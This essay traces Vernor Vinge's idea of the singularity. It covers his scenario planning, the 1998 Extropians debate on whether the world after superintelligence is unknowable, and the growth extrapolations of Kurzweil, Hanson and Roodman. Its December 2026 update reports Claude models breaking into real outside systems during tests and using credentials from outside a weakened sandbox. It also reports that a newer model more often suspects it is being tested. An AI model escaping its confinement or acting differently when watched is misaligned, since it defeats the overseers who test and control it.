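Vinge (2005) recommended scenario planning in an April talk to USENIX, an association of computing professionals. He first advised his audience, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", although he had himself dated the singularity by extending a trend. He also advised them not to accept any single grand projection. As an example of scenario planning, he gave the work on oil prices by the founders of Global Business Network, a consulting firm.

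A scenario planner writes several credible stories about the future without betting on one, then works out the early symptoms people would see if each were coming true. As these symptoms appear, people can take opportunities, change course or perhaps prevent a future they dislike. Vinge sketched four scenarios, three of which differed mainly in what happened to the exponential growth of computing power.

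| Scenario | Hardware growth | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The Machines Stop | Collapses | Ever greater reliance on similar chips, which one cause could disable together |
| Legacy Software Forever | Levels off | Bloated programs with little payoff, and huge software projects that fail |
| The Technological Singularity | Continues long enough to create humanity's successors | Programs that people train, teach or evolve instead of engineering them step by step |
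| Ubiquitous Law Enforcement | Continues for at least a few more years | Spectacular but malignant improvements in software |

Vinge supported the second scenario with a half-serious law that he called Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law. It holds that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware performance. Each doubling of hardware performance would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so software would improve only steadily even if hardware improved exponentially. Hardware a thousand times faster, or about ten doublings, would add only about ten of those small increments.

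In 2007 Vinge described that future in more detail as the "Age of Failed Dreams". In this scenario, large projects fail one after another, nobody can make good use of faster chips, and manufacturers stop hurrying to improve them. By 2040, aging nerds wander around their retirement homes asking what happened to the singularity.

The method suits a future that can't be foreseen past the singularity, because planners need only consider what people would see before it. It also gives people something to do. Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* quotes Vinge as saying that even with little hope of understanding the later world, "we can influence the initial conditions". Vinge admitted that scenarios do not cover every possible surprise. The more serious gap is the hard takeoff, which has no symptoms for planners to watch for.

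### The symptoms in December 2026

Vinge died on March 20, 2024, aged 79, as Locus reported. His range then had more than six years left, and it now has four. His 2007 definition requires something that surpasses people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Nothing had done so before 2005, so his lower limit held, and nothing has done so since. In some fields AI is now well ahead of what people had managed alone. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post of December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. But in October, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of its code changes.

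Machines have taken over higher-level work, as Vinge predicted. OpenAI reported in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. So far, the evidence that machines have caused unemployment is much weaker. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but the title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

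The symptoms that separate a singularity from the Age of Failed Dreams point strongly toward a singularity, and Murphy's counterpoint looks wrong, at least for now. Developers now train the most capable software instead of writing it step by step. Large projects have become easier. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July, Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code to a new language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising an AI. Buyers are still interested in hardware, and the total in The Next Web's October article *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* covers just five companies.

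Vinge gave no way to measure how fast ideas spread. He had only an impression that the time they took had shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, and he joked that his own imagination might be failing with age. His prediction that the idea of the singularity would become common is easier to judge, because Newsweek now explains the word to its readers.

Nobody has properly tested his claim about bans, because no major government has imposed one. Competition has worked much as he described, with companies racing toward systems that their own leaders call dangerous. Some of the people involved think he was wrong that nothing can be done. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development.

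In September the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Confinement failed because someone had set up the test environment wrongly and left it connected to the internet. Vinge had imagined a different kind of failure, in which a confined machine outwits its keepers over years of subjective time.

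The record on built-in rules is less favorable to Vinge. In November, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's newest model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent of test scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. The newer model is also more capable, so better behavior did not require a loss of ability, as Vinge had assumed it would. However, suspicions of being tested appeared more often in its output than in that of other recent Claude models, which makes its behavior outside tests harder to infer.

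All this has taken years, and people disagree about when it started, which matches Vinge's description of a soft takeoff. A hard takeoff could still follow, since by his definition it would give no obvious warning.

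## The 1998 debate over whether the future after superintelligence is unknowable

Five years after Vinge's essay, the economist Robin Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, persuaded Vinge to defend it in public. Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine one claim properly. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and that thirteen did, including him. He also invited I. J. Good, who did not contribute. Hanson (1998) describes the format in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*. Comments could run to 1,500 words, Vinge would reply, and two weeks of open argument would follow in September on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped to use technology to escape limits such as aging and death.

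Vinge was used to people doubting that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person. In this debate, he noted, critics most often disputed his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. So the exchange was largely about prediction, and many participants thought superintelligence was a real prospect.

### Three claims under one name

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his comment on Vinge, pointed out that "the singularity" could refer to any of three things:

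- **Verticality:** a time at which technology develops extremely fast
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence
- **Unpredictability:** a time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics

Vinge seemed to believe that superintelligence would arrive, that technology would race ahead, and that the results would be unpredictable. Bostrom could not tell which of these claims belonged to the definition of the singularity. If the first two came true but people could forecast the results fairly well, then either there had been no singularity, or there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom considered this a question about words, but wanted it settled so that people would stop talking past one another.

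Vinge answered by reducing his concept to two points. People could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for another few years, and progress would then be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The second point is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's Unpredictability, which it replaces. Vinge called verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence, which makes the speed of progress a separate forecast.

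Vinge also denied that anything would become infinite, and agreed that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably that it suggests otherwise. He had borrowed the word from general relativity for the point where a simple model stops working and people need "some more complicated description". The limit on prediction could therefore move if they found such a description.

The list had already been arguing about this in July. In a thread called *Re: The Singularity*, Damien Sullivan (1998) distinguished failing to predict what will happen from failing to imagine what could happen. The first is nothing new, since people in 1798 could not have predicted 1898, and people in 1898 could not have predicted 1998. Vinge was worried about the second. As a counterexample, Sullivan noted that Franklin had thought of cryonics, the preservation of the dead for later revival. Although one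 lucky guess doesn't show that people can forecast reliably, it does show that they can imagine possibilities two centuries ahead.

### Why steer toward a future nobody can know?

Bostrom saw that if strong unpredictability is true, people have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. If they can know nothing about the world after it, they cannot know how their present actions will affect that world. For example, a laboratory that accepts strong unpredictability has no grounds for thinking that spending an extra year testing a machine before switching it on will lead to a better world.

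Weak unpredictability has no such consequence. Even if the extra year raises the chance of a good outcome only from 50 to 51 percent, it could still be well worthwhile, because so many people would benefit. Steering requires knowing which way an action pushes the odds, but not a detailed picture of the result.

Bostrom's argument shows that it is inconsistent to hold the strong view and also give advice about the singularity, as Vinge often did. It doesn't prove that the future is knowable, since a belief can be both discouraging and true. In his reply to Hanson, Vinge said that if the takeoff is soft, speculating about superhuman minds is "a matter of life and death". Speculation can save lives only if some of it is right and people can tell which parts, so Vinge had in effect accepted Bostrom's point.

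Anders Sandberg worried that calling the future unknowable discouraged research. The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick quoted him as saying that many discussions ended with someone announcing that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity. Sandberg said this stopped all further inquiry, just as "It is the Will of God" does among religious believers, and made people feel helpless. Hanson agreed that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many smart people. He asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for trying to analyze the subject.

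In the July thread, for example, Hanson (1998) was answering a list member who did not see how "anyone who goes on two legs" could sensibly speculate about such a future. But others, including Vinge, speculated freely. Sandberg's warning also has no bearing on whether the claim is true, because it concerns how people use the claim. And the warning applies only to the strong version of the claim, because people who merely expect their forecasts to be poor have a reason to work harder on them.

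### Goldfish, insects and slower computers

Vinge had compared a person facing posthuman minds to a goldfish facing people, "permanently clueless" about what is going on. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem unable to think abstractly about anything. He rejected the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which each creature is baffled by everything far above it.

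Hanson drew on theories of language, logic and computation, which distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones. A pocket calculator can do only a few kinds of arithmetic, while a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can run any program that any other computer can. Hanson thought that language and abstraction made people general in this sense, so they could understand a greater mind at least in outline. Sullivan similarly compared superhuman and human minds to computers with large and small memories. He thought the real gap was between any computer and a wristwatch.

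The condition "given enough time" matters because if a mind runs a million times faster than a person's, a person who could follow every step would need 114 years to retrace one hour of its thought. Sullivan had accepted this in July. He compared people to an old computer chip trying to break codes that a much newer chip changes every day. The old chip might eventually break each code, but by then the code would be obsolete.

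Following an explanation is also different from thinking of it in advance. Hanson admitted that the best understanding of new minds might require concepts not yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop them or have them explained. A good teacher could probably have taught quantum mechanics to a physicist of 1800, but that physicist still could not have used it to forecast the transistor. Hanson's argument therefore defeats the claim that people would be "permanently clueless", but it leaves in place the limit proposed in the prediction-limit reading, a limit on what people can foresee with present concepts.

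Hanson saw a fog rather than an opaque wall, writing that vision "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". Earlier in the same comment, he had accepted that new kinds of mind might "somewhat thicken the fog". His position is therefore close to the weak version, although the words "as usual", taken literally, would rule out even weak unpredictability. He disagreed with the weak version mainly about how much thicker the fog gets.

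Hal Finney (1998), another list member, defended prediction even if people would be like insects compared with posthumans. He argued that an insect's behavior has a model of the world built into it, even if the insect understands nothing. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals, including people. Avoiding people is useful because some of them try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have done even better and have thrived alongside humans for a very long time. Finney suggested that people might similarly predict simple things about posthumans correctly while missing nearly everything in their thoughts.

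The comparison counts against strong unpredictability, but it offers less reassurance than it seems to. Natural selection shaped insects' reactions over a vast number of encounters with large animals, whereas people have never encountered a superintelligence. Insects also do badly when humans do something new, such as spraying a field with pesticide, because a butterfly's model of the world includes being chased but not being poisoned that way.

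### Unequal odds

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, proposed that a future is predictable to some degree if people have reason to consider some possibilities more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability that he would. By this standard, Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to say that people could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He added that their predictions might be much less reliable than before, which closely matches the wording of weak unpredictability.

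Nielsen's definition raises a problem for anyone who tries to express total ignorance as probabilities. Suppose one person divides the future into "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out" and gives each a probability of one half. Another divides it into "humanity flourishes", "humanity survives in misery" and "humanity dies out", and gives each one third. Both mean to express total ignorance, but the first puts extinction at 50 percent and the second at 33 percent because they listed the possibilities differently. A consistent defender of strong unpredictability would therefore have to refuse to give any probabilities.

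The definition is also very easy to meet. A forecaster who rates two outcomes at 51 and 49 percent meets it, as does one who rates them at 99 and 1. Meeting it refutes the claim that nothing useful can be known, but does little to show how much can be known.

Nielsen thought people could make progress by working out what even a superintelligence cannot do. Relativity makes it very likely that nothing can send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and their proof used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that a complete theory of physics might still hold undiscovered limits. There are also limits in computer science. The problem called Succinct Circuit Value is to work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Researchers have proved that no conventional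 computer can solve this efficiently in general, however clever its programmer.

Such limits would hold before and after a singularity. If a superintelligence began expanding into space today, physics would prevent it from reaching a star 100 light-years away within a century. But Bostrom had already made an exception for physics when he defined Unpredictability, so these limits do not refute the claim as he stated it. They also provide almost no information about what would happen to people. Nielsen conceded that they were "arguably not so interesting", and wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast.

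Nielsen concluded that Vinge's concept needed three separate hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | What it asserts | Nielsen's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant AI | Within a few decades AIs dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered | Very intelligent beings may not want to dominate, or may occupy a different niche |
| Incomprehensibility | If that happens, people can make no predictions beyond it | People can still give some futures higher odds than others |
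| Defeatist | Technology will achieve whatever physics allows, so prediction is pointless | Nobody yet knows what physics allows, and people can find out |

In support of the niche argument, Nielsen pointed out that humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth. Superintelligent machines might likewise exist alongside people without competing for the same things. In that case, some parts of human life would remain as predictable as before, so this argument also supports weak unpredictability. The comparison is flawed, though, because people kill bacteria in huge numbers whenever the two compete.

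Vinge accepted much of this. He found coexistence plausible and suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star. He had once proposed that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and measure success objectively, but he granted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that would remain out of reach.

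### Predicting what a superintelligence will want

Bostrom made predictions about more than physical limits. He expected a superintelligence to colonize space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he thought some of their behavior would be predictable from economics, because rational competitors respond to costs and opportunities in similar ways.

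Bostrom's prediction about space colonization conflicted with Vinge's view of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected alien civilizations. Vinge had suggested that advanced civilizations were too strange for people to interact with. If Bostrom was right, an old civilization nearby would have been hard to miss, because its colonists would have arrived. The lack of detections cannot settle the disagreement, because there may be no civilizations nearby or only strange ones. In his replies, Vinge said that self-destruction would explain the lack of detections better than the singularity did.

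Bostrom's boldest idea was to forecast the future from people's values. Because people would create or become the first superintelligence, they could influence its values. He argued that it would not change its most fundamental values, and that its technology would let it reshape the world to suit them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold when the superintelligence was built. Each value would define an end state containing as much of that value as possible, and the world would probably settle into one of these states. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because once history was on a track, it would follow it to the end.

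If the track hypothesis is true, even weak unpredictability is false for the long run. Human history is hard to forecast partly because many people with different aims interfere with one another. A single agent with fixed aims and overwhelming power would remove that difficulty, and the distant future might become easier to predict than next year's politics is now. The details could remain unknown. For example, someone might know that a superintelligence will create as much pleasure as possible, but not which physical structures will produce it or what it would feel like. Bostrom accepted that posthumans might be incomprehensible in that sense.

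The forecast rests on several assumptions about minds that nobody has seen. Dan Clemmensen had raised this problem in July, after Hanson offered his own paper as a mathematical prediction about life after the singularity. In *Re: The Singularity*, Clemmensen (1998) praised the paper's reasoning but objected that it began from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about a superintelligence's structure and motives. Bostrom's argument also depends on such assumptions. The creators must succeed in giving the machine the values they intend, and those values must last.

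Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the thirteen, thought in 1998 that the singularity was a good thing because superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is good, and more likely to act on it. Bostrom called it a mistake to suppose that a sufficiently intelligent being will abandon the aims it was given for some worthy goal. Both accepted that superintelligence was coming but made opposite predictions about its motives. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment and distrusted it for that reason. He observed that many successful ideologies had told people that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not that was true.

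Bostrom also described how predicting a superintelligence's behavior from its values could lead to a forecast of disaster. Its only goal might be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He saw nothing implausible in such a mind, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one, and he thought that giving a machine unintended values would take a serious mistake. Someone who considers that mistake likely can accept the rest of his argument and forecast a catastrophe.

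### How fast the world can change

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, doubted that a superintelligence could transform the world in days or weeks. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganized themselves enough to become noticeably more productive. Even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with gradual effects.

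More was writing about the speed of change, which also affects how well people can predict it. If the world is transformed in three weeks, people have to make any useful forecast before the change begins, using concepts from the old world. If the same transformation takes thirty years, they can correct their forecasts every year as events unfold. More's argument therefore counts against weak unpredictability, at least for forecasts made along the way. It helps less if someone wants to know at the start what the world will be like at the end, because the total change may be just as great.

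More's argument assumes that a superintelligence would still need human institutions, though he made an exception if advanced robotics and nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, arrived first. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had likewise argued that anyone who went through a singularity would still depend on the people left behind. Vinge disagreed. He thought such beings would soon have their own infrastructure, and he still expected a very fast transition. More's prediction remains untested because no AI yet surpasses people at everything.

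### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge replied most fully to Hanson's point about goldfish, admitting that he had no "killer argument" against it. He still thought the mild form of his claim, that the superhuman world would be qualitatively different and less knowable, was "very credible". His intuition still favored the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found "a more level-headed view of superhumanity", like Hanson's, increasingly plausible.

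Vinge described a superhuman mind that people might be able to imagine. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part is probably small. A superhuman mind might have a self-aware part no deeper than a person's but make decisions using information from a vastly larger unconscious system. It would be a lot like a human "with extraordinarily good 'intuition'".

This helps us picture the creature but does little to help us predict what it will do. Someone who understands how a president chooses between options may still be unable to guess the choice without seeing the secret briefings. In Vinge's example, the briefings would come from a system that no human could survey.

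Vinge also attached a short essay from 1996 about the world after the singularity. He wrote that people who feared that world were reasoning from how humans treat animals. He preferred comparisons with bacteria and companies. Bacteria compete, but they also exchange genes, so losers often contribute to later solutions. When a company fails, few people die and much of its knowledge survives. He imagined a network of superhuman minds that merged and separated as their tasks required. He thought such a world might threaten the idea of a lasting self but "need not be a cruel world".

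Vinge called this one "possible flavor of unknowability" and did not present it as a forecast. Still, the outcome it suggests depends mostly on the comparison he chose. The treatment of animals suggests disaster while bacteria suggest sharing, and he had no evidence about superhuman minds favoring either comparison. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, complained that the debate came down either to how a specific AI would behave, which people could argue about, or to "battling analogies", which they could not resolve.

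Several participants said the limit depends on the observer. Alexander Chislenko, who studied complex systems, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer. Most people had already reached this horizon, he wrote, since they could not follow the technology around them. He remembered the excitement over hyperbolic population growth, and warned that extending a trend without studying its mechanism is "just a mental exercise". He had done such an exercise with his son, calculating how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

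Michael Lorrey extended the idea, arguing that people would become more intelligent as they approached the singularity. They would then see further, so the horizon would keep moving ahead of them and nobody would ever reach it.

On 19 September Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would be more correct to call the singularity a horizon. He kept "singularity" because he thought the change would probably be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and because "horizon" implies that the same person arrives on the other side. He noted that a four-cell embryo becomes a child, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had traveled to a new horizon. His reply gives a reason to doubt that today's forecasters would still exist as the same people, but it answers Lorrey only in part, because whoever replaced them could make forecasts too.

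Vinge treated disaster as a possible result of the singularity, not as part of its definition. When the novelist David Brin listed self-destruction and the singularity as separate possible futures, Vinge replied that his version of the singularity "does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". In his reply to Sandberg, he imagined two countries racing to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. Spying would keep them level, the race would be decided in its final hours, and both sides would take very large risks. "That might be a real extinction event," he wrote. The danger in this scenario comes from human behavior before the singularity, so Vinge could describe it without claiming to know what the machines would do.

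### Hanson's verdict

On 7 September Hanson wrote to the list that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, though Vinge still liked the word for some reason. Hanson found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". He thought the remaining disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge expected superhuman AI within decades and an equally drastic change within a few years of its arrival.

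Hanson took Vinge to be arguing that progress speeds up when the processors driving it run faster, and he saw two problems. First, progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed. Second, computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might matter only after they passed some threshold, because their total power was still too small compared with that of human brains. Hanson answered that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy would double about every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind.

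The disagreement about timing is also a disagreement about prediction. If both sides accept that change on this scale could not be understood with present concepts, then Vinge's dates determine whether the limit affects people now alive or only their remote descendants. Yudkowsky made a similar point on the list. He asked skeptics whether they would accept that the world in a million years would look unknowable, and argued that if so, they were objecting only to the speed of change.

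Vinge sent the list a fuller statement on 16 September. He repeated his two points and said that they left the form of the posthuman world "not at all specified or restricted". If he had to bet, he thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff in a widely distributed computer system. The second most likely was no singularity, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Two outcomes tied for third: people amplifying their own intelligence, and humans and machines merging gently into a global organism. This ranking covers whether and how the singularity would happen, so Vinge could give it without predicting what would follow. But he also ranked scenarios for the posthuman world, which by Nielsen's definition makes that world partly predictable.

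Hanson gave up the same day, saying "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to analyze, but concluded that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about when these changes would come and how fast, but did not treat them as part of the concept and would not elaborate on or defend them. A few days earlier, Hanson had said he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky (1998) objected that Vinge was busy and that someone else's analysis would count too.

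Hanson's summary is a little unfair. "Less understandable" is a more specific claim than "big", because a change can be enormous and still easy to follow. But Vinge never explained how to measure understanding, or how much less of it would count as a difference in kind. Sullivan showed how much the choice of measure matters by imagining human beings dissolving into a soup of thinking abilities. In his scenario, a science-fiction writer might find the world impossible to write about, while an economist records only "a modest increase in GNP".

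The claim that the future after superintelligence is unknowable outlasted the debate. *ANNOUNCE: Singularity Discussion in Extropy Online* (Chislenko, 1998), which advertised the published exchange that November, still called the singularity "a matter of controversy". When Vinge spoke to the Long Now Foundation in 2007, Brand's *Vernor Vinge* summarized him as believing in a transformation so profound that "the other side of it is unknowable". In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More likewise wrote that Vinge had meant a point after which people cannot conceive of life.

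## Extrapolating growth through the singularity: Kurzweil, Hanson, Roodman and Nordhaus

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level in 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045. Vinge was reluctant to describe the world after the singularity, but Kurzweil has written at length about how people will live in it. Robin Hanson, David Roodman and William Nordhaus approached the subject through economics. They wrote less about the machines and searched records of economic output for signs that growth might be about to accelerate.

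### Life after 2045

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He predicts that by then people will have merged with their technology and will live as long as they want, and that no distinction will remain between human and machine or between physical and virtual reality. By 2100, he expects the nonbiological part of human intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided brain. He calls this period "neither utopian nor dystopian", but nearly everything he predicts about it is welcome.

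Kurzweil does expect the changes to look like a rupture in history, but he attributes that view to "unenhanced biological humanity". The rupture depends on the observer, as Chislenko's horizon did, so Kurzweil's singularity is neither a limit on his own forecasting nor a disaster.

Kurzweil argues from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technological progress speeds up further progress. He estimates that the rate doubles every decade. If it holds steady within each decade and then doubles, the twentieth century contains 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or about 20 years of progress at the speed of 2000. The twenty-first contains 20 + 40 + 80 and so on up to 10,240, or about 20,000 years, which is the figure he gives, and half of that progress falls in the 2090s.

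Kurzweil forecast 20 years' worth of progress between 2000 and 2014, but nobody can check whether it happened because nobody knows how to measure a year's worth of progress.

### A curve with no special point

An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, apart from scale. If the curve 2^t starts ten steps later, every value is 1,024 times larger, and dividing by 1,024 gives the original curve. Kurzweil often refers to the "knee of the curve", where growth seems to turn explosive, and he marks one on a chart, but the knee comes from the chart's scale. On a chart of ten doublings, the bend appears around the seventh or eighth, while on a chart of twenty it appears around the seventeenth and the first ten doublings look flat.

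In the mathematical appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil shows that if knowledge W grows at a rate proportional to W raised to any power above 1, it reaches infinity at a definite date (a singular point), as population does in von Foerster's equation. He rejects such laws because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a universe with finite matter and energy. He thinks the trends fit growth at a rate of W log W instead. If u is the natural logarithm of W, then u grows at a rate equal to u, which is ordinary exponential growth. W equals e^u, so it is a double exponential, which becomes enormous very quickly but stays finite at every date.

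The year 2045 must therefore come from a threshold that Kurzweil chose. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by then people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". A billion is about 30 doublings. If capability doubles every year, a threshold of a million would bring the date forward to 2035, and a threshold of a trillion would push it back to 2055. Kurzweil's own threshold seems to have moved. In September 2026, the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (itmania.hu) gave his forecast for 2045 as an increase of up to a millionfold, a thousand times smaller than the earlier figure for the same year.

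The 2029 date has a similar history. According to Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a Popular Mechanics article, Kurzweil reasoned in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive once machines could perform a trillion operations per second, which he expected in 2029. The Yale economist Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used an estimate for the brain that is a million times higher, or 20 more doublings of speed, and noted that a desktop computer could already perform ten trillion operations per second. Computers had therefore passed Kurzweil's threshold without reaching human-level AI, so raw speed was at best one of the requirements.

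Kurzweil uses a parable about a lake to show how exponential growth surprises people. Lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the lake, so the owner goes on vacation, and seven doublings later they have covered the whole surface and killed the fish. The parable is effective, but it ends at the point where the growth must also end, because the lake has no room for an eighth doubling. Kurzweil answers that when one technology reaches its limit, another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes.

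### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil still predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as people, for 2029, itmania.hu reports. That date looks much less eccentric than it did in 2005. In January 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compared it with a forecast of 2033 for "strong AGI" on the forecasting site Metaculus and one of 2031 for fully automated coding from a model by the AI Futures group. AI has since overtaken people in parts of mathematics, but it cannot yet "do everything that any human being can do", the standard *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes from Kurzweil. His forecast could still come true in the three years left.

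Some of his smaller forecasts are easier to score. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil thought five to ten years was more realistic. No such drug had appeared by 2015. Semaglutide, which American regulators approved for weight loss in 2021, works largely by making people want less food. Kurzweil also expected that in the 2020s nanotechnology would make almost any product from cheap raw materials, but nobody has built a device that can do this. His newest forecast is that in 2032 medicine will begin to add at least a year of healthy life for every year people live. Gefen (2026) reports in *By 2032, we will defeat aging* that scientists are intrigued but far from convinced.

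Kurzweil's economic forecast did worst. In a 2001 essay he argued that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year, and that recessions would be short and shallow. The Foundation for American Innovation found that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the 1930s came between those two years. Kurzweil left the key paragraph out of later reprints of the essay.

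Kurzweil's explanation, in his 2024 book, is that official statistics miss the value of free digital services. He priced the time Americans spent on Facebook in 2020 at the minimum wage and got $287 billion, which is only about 1.4 percent of that year's US output. Spread over the 15 years in which Facebook grew, that would add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. Even the trillion dollars he suggests for all social media would add only about 0.3 points.

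### Hanson's growth modes

On 11 September 1998, during the email debate with Vinge, Hanson finished the first version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which estimated the speed of the next great change. Hanson (1998) treats economic history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. He fitted his model to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. The oldest are population estimates, which can stand in for output because output per person hardly changed for most of that time.

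His May 2000 revision gives these figures for his preferred model. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
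| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

If the next mode speeds up by one of the same three ratios, its doubling time will be 6.3 years divided by that ratio, or between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, world output would grow almost seven-million-fold in a year. Hanson accepted that an economy growing like this would run into physical limits within a few decades at most.

The change would also come with very little warning. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by 6 percent in 2041, compared with less than 0.4 percent the year before. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the previous two million years.

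Three ratios are a small sample, and one of them doesn't describe an economy. The result also depends on how the model handles the industrial revolution. A simpler version, which adds four exponentials together, fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent compared with 1.7. The simpler version put the next doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. The possible dates for the change varied even more widely, and some had already passed when Hanson published them.

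Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, very close to the actual 37-fold, while the version he preferred predicted 22-fold. His preferred version then overestimated growth after 2000. Its constants imply growth of a little over 5 percent a year from 2000 to 2019, which would have multiplied world output by about 2.7, but output only doubled.

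Hanson's forecast gives a growth rate and a rough date but almost nothing about what most people would want to know, such as what the economy would produce or how people would fare. He admitted he found it hard to see how any economy could grow so fast, and suggested that the most likely way was for computers to replace most human labor. If he is right, the post-singularity world is only weakly unpredictable, because people can forecast roughly when the faster growth would begin and how fast it would be.

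### Roodman's random history

Hanson's exponentials never reach infinity unless ever faster growth modes keep arriving. Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked whether history might instead be one continuous acceleration. He set out the mathematics in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) and explained it for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

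He began with estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, when about four million people each produced roughly $400 a year. Then he took von Foerster's equation and put output, y, in place of population:

growth rate = s·y^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. Any B above zero makes growth hyperbolic. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which means that the growth rate rises by about 46 percent when the economy doubles in size.

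History is not that smooth, so he added two terms:

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + ε

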